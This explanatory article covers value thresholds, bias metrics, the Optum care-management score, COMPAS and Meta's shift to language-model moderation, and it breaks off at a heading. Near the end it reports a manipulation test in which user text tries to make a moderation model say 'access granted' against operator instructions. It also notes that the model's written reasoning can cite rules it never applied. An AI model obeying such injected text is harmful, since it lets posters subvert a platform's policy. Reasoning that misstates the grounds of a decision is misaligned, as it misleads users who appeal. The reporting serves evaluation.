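# AI models in content moderation, medical triage and legal decisions: value judgements and bias

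## How value judgements enter automated decisions, and how bias is measured

Content moderation, medical triage and court work all require people to sort cases under uncertainty, and organisations in all three fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the sorting. Content moderation means screening what users post on a platform and removing what breaks its written rules, or content policy. Triage means ranking patients by urgency so that staff and beds go first to those who need them most. In courts, AI systems estimate risks, search case law and draft text for judges.

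Some errors of these systems are mistakes of fact, such as when a model misreads a sentence or overlooks a symptom. Others result from a value-laden decision, which facts alone cannot settle because it also depends on how much weight each interest or kind of error gets. With any given model, a platform that wants to catch more hate speech must accept that it will also remove more harmless posts, and a hospital that wants to miss fewer heart attacks must examine more people who only have heartburn. Better models reduce the number of needless removals and examinations this requires, but people must still decide how many needless examinations are acceptable to avoid missing one heart attack.

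### Three ordinary cases

A user might repeat an ethnic slur in a post to complain about having been called it, and another user might report the post under a platform policy that bans slurs. Removing the post would silence somebody who has just suffered abuse, but allowing all quoted slurs would let abusers easily disguise their attacks. On large platforms, such a post usually goes first through a classifier, a model that only sorts items into fixed categories, usually by giving each a score. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms. People mostly handle edge cases and appeals, or label training data.

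Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a health app that his chest has felt tight since breakfast. The cause could be a heart attack or a pulled muscle, and the app has to suggest an ambulance, an appointment or rest. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does (often the judgement of a panel of doctors), and over-triage means rating the patient as more urgent. For triage inside hospitals, researchers have mostly studied statistical models. In *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 works and often found logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of patient data into a probability, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Only two of the works tested a language model (also called a large language model, or LLM), which is an AI model that is trained on text and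 answers written instructions. Consumer health chatbots run on such models.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person charged with a crime can wait for trial at home, and on what conditions. Suppose the person is a 24-year-old woman arrested for shoplifting who missed a court date last year. Some US courts would calculate her score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up fixed points for nine factors. *How the PSA Works*, published by the US pretrial reform initiative APPR, lists age, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings among them. The points convert into two scales from 1 to 6, one for the likelihood of missing court and one for the likelihood of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. The court date she missed last year adds to her points on both scales.

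Organisations also combine these tools. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that applies a customer's own moderation policy, and warns that it is slower and more expensive than a classifier. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the posts relevant to a given risk, and sends only those to the language model.

### What the system predicts

A value choice can enter such a system through what it predicts, the threshold above which it acts, its written policy or prompt, or the preferences a language model acquired in training.

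Designers choose what a tool will predict before they calculate anything. The PSA's designers chose missed hearings and new arrests. Arrests depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do, so two people who behave alike can differ in their risk of arrest. APPR counts even an arrest by citation or summons, where the person is not jailed. None of the predicted outcomes covers what a person loses by being in jail, such as a job or a flat. A designer who cared most about those losses would have built a different tool from the same court records.

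Triage researchers face the same choice. Some of the models Souza and colleagues reviewed reproduce the urgency level on an established triage scale, and others predict later events such as death or admission to intensive care. A model that copies nurses' ratings will also copy their habits, good and bad. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) points out that most moderation models learn from the labels people gave to earlier posts, not from the policy text, so any inconsistency among the labellers passes into the model.

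### The threshold

Most of these systems produce a probability, or a score that people treat as one. The system acts, for example by removing a post, when the score is above a threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation set-up at Meta in which the model receives an instruction, the policy and the post, and returns the probability that the post breaks the policy. Engineers then set the threshold to meet a target for accuracy or cost.

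Two errors are possible. A false positive is acting when one should not have, and a false negative is failing to act when one should have. Call the cost of acting wrongly c_w, the cost of a miss c_m, and the probability that action is warranted p. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × c_m. Acting is the cheaper course when

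(1 − p) × c_w < p × c_m

Adding p × c_w to both sides gives c_w < p × (c_w + c_m), and therefore

p > c_w / (c_w + c_m)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula, and medicine has long had a related one in Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* restates. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a miss is 20 times worse than a wrongful action, the system should act when the probability is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful action is 10 times worse, as a judge might think of jailing someone who would have returned to court, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

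Suppose the man with the tight chest has a 10% probability of a heart attack. Whether he should go to hospital then depends on how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a needless visit. If it is 20 times as bad, he should go, and if the two are equally bad, he should not. Among 100 patients like him, sending everybody produces 90 needless visits, and sending nobody produces 10 missed heart attacks, which at 20 to 1 are as bad as 200 needless visits.

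Doctors reason this way without the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. The ratio between the two harms can also be worked out from the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk has in effect judged the untreated disease 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Anyone who picks a threshold therefore picks such a ratio, knowingly or not. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no ratio is right everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may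 each have good reason for a different one.

For bail, local officials make this choice openly, by drawing up a grid that matches PSA scores to levels of supervision, from none to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the score is not itself a recommendation, and the grid does not include detention because the law governs who is eligible for it. Officials can also depart from the score. A person with no record who is charged with serious violence will score very low, but many jurisdictions assign them a higher level of supervision anyway.

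The formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all cases rated at 10%, about one in ten turns out to be true. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that scores that only rank cases are not enough. When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and moving the threshold between them changes few decisions. Liu and colleagues address this by running the model several times on the same post and averaging the results. The harm from an error can also differ from case to case, and then each case needs its own threshold. Missing a death threat, for example, is worse than missing an advertisement for fake watches.

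### A million posts

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break its rules. This 1% is the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the property being predicted. The classifier flags 90% of the violating posts and 2% of the innocent ones, and the platform removes whatever is flagged. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts, leaving 1,000 up, and also removes 19,800 of the 990,000 innocent posts. More than two-thirds of the removals are mistakes, because innocent posts outnumber violating ones 99 to 1. With a base rate of 10%, the same classifier would produce 90,000 correct removals and 18,000 wrongful ones.

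Whether the platform should use this classifier depends on how much worse one type of error is than the other. In the table, the less serious error has a weight of 1, and if the two are equally serious, both have a weight of 1. The table gives the total weight of all errors with the classifier and with no removals.

| Weighting | Act above | Cost with the classifier | Cost of removing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
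| A miss is 20 times worse | 4.8% | 39,800 | 200,000 |
| Equal costs | 50% | 20,800 | 10,000 |
| A wrongful removal is 10 times worse | 91% | 199,000 | 10,000 |

At this setting, the classifier takes down 19,800 innocent posts and 9,000 violating ones, so it is worth using only for someone who thinks leaving up a violating post is more than 2.2 times as bad as taking down an innocent one. Anyone else would do better to raise the threshold, which would take down fewer innocent posts but leave up more violating ones, or to switch the classifier off.

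Real platforms report better figures than this invented one. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of removed content that broke the rules. It is 31% in the example, while Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To reach 91% and still catch 9,000 violations, the invented classifier could wrongly remove only about 890 posts, which is 0.09% of all posts but 9% of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also measures wrongful removals against all posts, putting them at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, 0.1% would still be hundreds of millions. Precision also leaves out the violations that stayed up, so a platform can improve it by removing less.

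### Written policies and learned preferences

A classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, so changing a rule usually requires new labels and retraining. With a language model, the platform can put the policy in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents this as a way to change enforcement by editing a document. OpenAI recommends that such a prompt contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few examples close to the line between permitted and forbidden content.

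The detailed instructions in these prompts contain value judgements. The sample spam policy in the guide includes an instruction to lower the severity by one level in unclear cases, which favours the person who posted. It also calls for the highest severity when spam comes with signs of abuse or violence, which favours the people who would read the post. These instructions act as a threshold, but the policy doesn't give a number, and a reader would have trouble inferring one.

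Language models also receive instructions from their developers, which take priority over those of the business using the model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a platform that appears to be writing hard rules is in effect adding one more instruction to a set that may conflict with it. They doubt that prompts alone can steer a model reliably enough to govern a community.

A language model that has to choose between "go to hospital now" and "see a doctor tomorrow" will choose even if the prompt doesn't say how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless visit. It falls back on a default from its training, which Yamin and colleagues see little reason to expect will match the preferences of clinicians, patients or health organisations. They propose a way to uncover that default. The tester asks the model for the probability of an emergency, asks for a recommendation in a separate conversation,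 and looks for the threshold that best fits the pairs of answers. If a model recommends waiting when its estimate is 30% and hospital when its estimate is 60%, its threshold lies somewhere between. It therefore behaves as though a missed emergency were between 0.7 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless visit, a ratio few hospitals would write into a protocol for chest pain.

Models also have default opinions, for instance on what counts as hateful. A user can try to shift these with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with given traits or views.

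### Bias and noise

Bias concerns who bears the harm from these decisions, and the simplest way to measure it is to compare error rates between groups. In the earlier example with 19,800 wrongful removals, suppose that a fifth of the innocent posts come from speakers of a minority dialect. If the classifier flags 1% of the majority's innocent posts and 6% of the minority's, 11,880 of the wrongful removals, or 60%, are of posts by minority speakers. The overall rate is still 2%, so it doesn't reveal the difference. When base rates differ between groups, equal error rates can also conflict with other reasonable measures of fairness.

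Comparing error rates requires knowing the right answers, and in value-laden decisions those answers are themselves judgements. Meta, for example, bases its precision figures on reviewers' labels for a sample of removals. It acknowledges that these reviewers sometimes err, and may have two label the same item, with a third to break ties.

An identity-swap test does not require a known right answer. The tester runs each case twice, changing only a trait such as race or sex, and compares the answers. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. Since nothing else about the patient or defendant differs, a flip appears to show that the trait changed the answer.

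An answer that changes when a trait is swapped is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because language models are noisy. They usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Their answers also depend on wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that every swap changes the text along with the trait, so a model may be reacting to the edit itself. As a control, they propose rewording the case without changing its meaning, altering about as many words as the swap did, and counting the changed answers again. If swapping the sex changes 12% of answers and harmless rewording changes 11%, little of the effect can be attributed to sex. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for such audits, adds reruns of the same items with a different random shuffle and a different batch size, to measure how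 many answers change when the case stays the same.

Here, bias means errors that lean one way, and noise means answers that vary between runs. Suppose a tester changes the stated race of 100 patients from white to Black, and the model's answer on urgency flips for 12 of them. If six patients become more urgent and six less, the test gives no sign of bias. If 11 become less urgent and one becomes more urgent, the test does show signs of bias, since 12 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction only about three times in a thousand. The flip rate is 12% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also misses any change too small to cross the threshold, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability that the model gives to "yes". Noise is also a fault, because a patient's advice shouldn't depend on the run, but it needs a different remedy, since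 averaging over many runs reduces noise but not bias.

A model that clearly treats groups differently is not necessarily wrong to do so. Age and sex affect the likelihood of many diseases, and a doctor who ignored them would be a worse doctor. Yang and colleagues state that their method measures how sensitive a model is to a trait, not whether it should be. Identity-swap tests also miss any trait that the tester doesn't think to change, whereas comparing error rates can reveal harm that arises through dialect or address.

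These measures all apply to a model's output, but in hospitals and courts a person usually makes the final decision. Whether that person catches a biased recommendation depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it.

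## Two earlier scoring systems: extra medical care and pretrial release

Much of the argument about bias in automated decisions goes back to two scoring systems widely used before language models. One ranked US patients for extra medical care, and the other, COMPAS, rated how likely defendants were to be arrested again. Neither took race as an input, so an identity-swap test would not have revealed a problem in either. Outsiders found the disparities by comparing the scores with what later happened to Black and white people.

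### The care-management score

US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations use a risk score to choose whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores. By industry estimates, such tools screen about 200 million people in the United States each year.

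The researchers had data that outsiders rarely see, covering the score's inputs, target and output, and the patients' later health and costs. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

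Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

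### How equal scores hid unequal illness

The programme was meant to help the patients with the greatest health needs. No insurance database records need, so the developer made the model predict the next year's medical spending. Obermeyer (2024) grants in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, that spending seems a reasonable substitute, since sick people do generate costs.

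The model was trained on insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients, so checking its scores against actual spending would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

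Spending depends on how much care people get as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, conflicts with work or child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

Two patients might have the same four illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has no car, misses appointments and costs $8,200. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, so if the programme has one place left, it will go to the person who already gets more care. Leaving race out of the model doesn't prevent this, because the claims history still reflects the lower spending.

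The system predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need, which its data did not contain. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as less accurate for Black patients, which is true when the score is used to predict need but not when it is used to predict cost. This difference matters to auditors. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model.

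### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without race, changing only the target. For the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest, the table gives their share of all costs, of avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and of active chronic illnesses, and the percentage who were Black.

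| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which is a drawback for an organisation that mainly wants to control spending. The choice of target therefore depends on the programme's purpose. The researchers accept that saving money is part of that purpose, but they point out that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, which favours avoidable cost or illness as the target.

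The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the proportion of Black patients in the automatically selected group, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses from the year that the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital knows in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve in practice.

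The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

### Cost prediction since 2019

The product was Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not" (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). They called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*).

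Obermeyer told the senators in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of health needs. He wants public health programmes to refuse to pay for products labelled this way. An undated Optum product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises forecasts of both spending and the need for medical services.

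Researchers have also looked for ways to spot a bad target before anyone uses it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examined the three targets in the table using a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race. This sample, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the target that produced the least bias.

California has gone further and replaced the single forecast with several. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes a scoring system for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. Each adult gets five predictions: two for physical and behavioural health crises, two for underuse of physical and behavioural health services, and one for social risk. The highest of the five determines the person's overall tier, so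 someone can reach the top tier because they seldom see a doctor.

The department wanted no more than about 10% of members in the top tier, and it compared three ways of setting the thresholds. It chose the one that catches a similar share of each kind of bad outcome, partly because it performed best across groups defined by race, language, age and sex. Another option would have caught the most bad outcomes overall. The top tier includes 23% of the adults who go on to have one of the predicted outcomes, and about 57% of the adults in that tier have one. The state has yet to decide how health plans will use the tiers. The models are still trained on claims and enrolment records, which contain little about undiagnosed illness.

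### COMPAS in Broward County

The company Northpointe developed the COMPAS software (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. Race and skin colour are not among the inputs, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out.

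In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. The analysis covered 7,214 defendants. The percentages below come from the published counts for Black and white defendants.

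| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives false positive rates, and the third gives false negative rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. Among defendants who were arrested again, low scores were more common for white defendants than for Black defendants. Even when ProPublica counted only high scores as warnings, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

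### The developer's reply

Northpointe defended COMPAS by a different standard, under which a fair score must mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. The last row of the table supports this defense, since people of both races with a medium or high score were arrested again at similar rates. Statisticians call this rate the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is the same measure as the precision that Meta reports for its removals.

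On the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right". ProPublica's measure gives the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend gets a bad score anyway, which matters to that defendant. Northpointe's gives the chance that a bad score is correct, which matters to a judge who has to use it.

COMPAS, however, was less fair to women than to men by the company's own standard. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores, so a judge who read a high score the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

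Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's work rested on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Barenstein later found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had mistakenly required two full years of follow-up only for people without a new arrest, so its data contained too many people who had been re-arrested. Correcting this lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

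The correction hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people without a new arrest and the second only among people with one. It does lower the PPV, from 61% to about 52% if the base rate falls to 36.2% and ProPublica's overall error rates stay the same. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS looks like a weaker predictor than before.

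*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) says COMPAS is at most about 65% accurate, roughly the same as people without criminal justice expertise. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests and did not measure sentences, so its evidence does not support the paper's claim that it showed COMPAS gives Black people longer probation or prison terms more often. The effect on confinement also depends on how judges respond to the scores. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which still describes COMPAS as a tool for parole recommendations, cites 2024 research by Williams, Papp and Brayne in which COMPAS reduced confinement overall but widened racial disparities.

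### Why both standards cannot hold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict follows from arithmetic. In any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group arrested again. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people not arrested again who had a high-risk label. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people arrested again who did not have that label. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with the label who were arrested again.

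The formula follows from counting the people in a group of N. Of these, p × N are arrested again, and p × (1 − FNR) × N of those have the high-risk label. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so there are p × (1 − FNR) × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing this by the (1 − p) × N people who are not arrested again cancels N and gives the false positive rate.

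Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people are arrested again and 325 of them have the label. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong labels for every three correct ones, or about 217 wrong labels among the other 500 people. In the second group the base rate is 40%, so 260 of the 400 people arrested again have the label, and so do about 173 of the other 600. In the formula:

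First group: 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.433, or about 43%

Second group: 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.289, or about 29%

The label is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of future arrests, but people who will not be arrested again are one and a half times as likely to get it in the first group as in the second. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 43%, to match the first group's, would make either the PPV or the miss rate unequal. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the score would have to miss only 2.5% of future arrests in the second group, against 35% in the first. If the miss rates stayed equal, the PPV in the second group would fall to 0.5, so the same label would mean a 60% risk in the first group and a 50% risk in the second.

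Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted the average score among people who are arrested again to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average among people who are not. Call these averages a and b. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

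p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and therefore

b = (1 − a) × p / (1 − p)

If the base rates differ, the same a and b can satisfy this equation in both groups only when a = 1 and b = 0, which means the score predicts every case perfectly. If prediction is imperfect, all three conditions can hold only when the base rates are equal.

### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that a court must choose between standards, but they do not establish which one it should prefer or justify every gap between groups. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both races, at the overall values in ProPublica's data, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. On this calculation, differing base rates account for about three-quarters of the gap, and the rest was not mathematically necessary.

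A better score also shrinks the gap. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, base rates of 50% and 40% give false positive rates of 20% and 13%. The difference is 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for the weaker score. Officials can also reduce the harm of each error. A wrong label harms a defendant far less if it leads to a text message about the next hearing than if it leads to weeks in jail.

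Some differences between groups are due to chance. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) trains new models on a dataset the US National Institute of Justice built in 2021 and tests whether gaps between racial groups are larger than chance would explain. In ProPublica's counts, the gap in false positive rates is about 13 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so chance cannot explain it. The gap in PPV is just under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

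### Re-arrest as a stand-in for crime

Both proofs take the base rates as given. For COMPAS, these are re-arrest rates, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. Arrest records also influence the scores, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that racial profiling affects who has prior arrests.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and the police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group but only 50% in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate, and the score can still meet Northpointe's standard.

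The care-management score had the same weakness, but Obermeyer and colleagues could check the score against diagnoses and blood tests. Courts have no similar record of crimes that nobody reported or solved, so nobody can tell from ProPublica's data how much of the 12-point difference in base rates came from behaviour and how much from policing.

Policing may not explain all of the difference. ProPublica's account mentions a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp of a different risk score, covering about 34,000 federal offenders. Black offenders had higher average scores, and the researchers concluded that bias did not account for this. But they too had to use arrests to measure reoffending.

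A court could ask for predictions of violent crime only, on the theory that police have less discretion over whom to arrest for a robbery than for a minor drug offence. But violent re-arrests are much rarer, so a larger share of the people flagged would be false positives. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS's separate violence score predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. Black defendants were again twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk.

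## Meta's replacement of human content reviewers with language models

Language models now handle much of the content review on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, had reportedly moved about half of its human review work to these models by June 2026. Outsiders have no records for them comparable to the public records of defendants' later arrests that let ProPublica check COMPAS. The public evidence on the models' performance consists mainly of Meta's own test results and unnamed employees' accounts to the press.

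### From classifiers and reviewers to language models

Meta used to rely on both classifiers and human reviewers to moderate content. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software could remove a post automatically when a violation was nearly certain. It queued less certain cases for reviewers, ranking them by severity, how widely they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. Meta's *Detecting violations* gives the number of reviewers as over 15,000.

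In January 2025 Meta narrowed its automatic searches to focus on illegal content and the most severe violations. It reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had since halved, while violating content had become hardly more common in most areas. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, replied that part of the improvement came from searching for fewer kinds of violation, because a platform that removes fewer minor violations also removes fewer innocent posts by accident.

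In May 2025 Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas and that it was using them to clear some items from review queues, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which language models were better at spotting fake celebrity accounts than both human reviewers and the existing automation.

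Meta announced the larger change on 19 March 2026. It said it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years", once each had consistently outperformed current methods, and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with abuse on its platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

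By June, language models had replaced roughly half of all human review requests, and Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, went further than the plan The Decoder describes and expected the models soon to make virtually all decisions on posts and advertisements. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times's sources said that Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality.

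### How a post passes through such a system

Meta has not published how its new system works. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, shows how a language model can apply a written policy, though Meta's system may differ in important details.

In the first section's example, a user repeats an ethnic slur to complain about having been called it. Another user reports the post or a classifier flags it, and software then routes it. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that under the older arrangement, posts went to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. Even then, a user's report did not always reach a person, because Meta let its software decide the cases it could analyse.

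In the new arrangement, the post goes to a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that receives the policy together with the post, writes out its reasoning and then gives a label. In a sample answer from OpenAI, the label comes with the numbers of the rules the post broke, a confidence level and one sentence explaining that the post dehumanises a protected group by comparing its members to animals.

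The label for the quoted slur depends on whether the policy makes an exception for people who report abuse against themselves. If the policy also bans slurs outright, it has to state which rule takes precedence. OpenAI advises policy writers to settle such conflicts explicitly and to send ambiguous cases to a person, especially where regions or languages differ. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) seemed to work best, though the model can handle much longer ones. A platform with long rules therefore has a reason to shorten them, and whoever shortens them chooses which exceptions to drop.

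The platform's software acts on the label, for example by deleting or hiding the post, and notifies the user. A model that cites a rule and gives a reason could make these notices more informative than a classifier's score would, but the reason can be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not match the policy they were given. A user who appeals based on such reasoning may argue against a rule that played no part in the decision.

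The last step is the appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says users can still appeal, and that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Meta's March announcement did not specify who decides an appeal over a single post. If the same model reviewed the appeal under the same policy, it would correct random errors but tend to repeat systematic ones.

### How reliable the stand-in is

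OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The larger version was correct on 46.3% of items, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal counterpart, and 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made the larger version. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

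People who post can also write text intended to manipulate the model. OpenAI recommends giving the model the policy as the operator's instructions and the post as a user's message. In one test, a user's message was written to make the model say "access granted", which the operator's instructions forbade unless a secret condition was met. The attempt failed in 73% of cases with the larger version of the model and 51% with the smaller one. The test used the models as chatbots, so it does not measure how often a spammer could get a moderation system to approve a post. However, it suggests a weakness that simpler classifiers lack because they do not follow instructions.

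### Rules that nobody wrote

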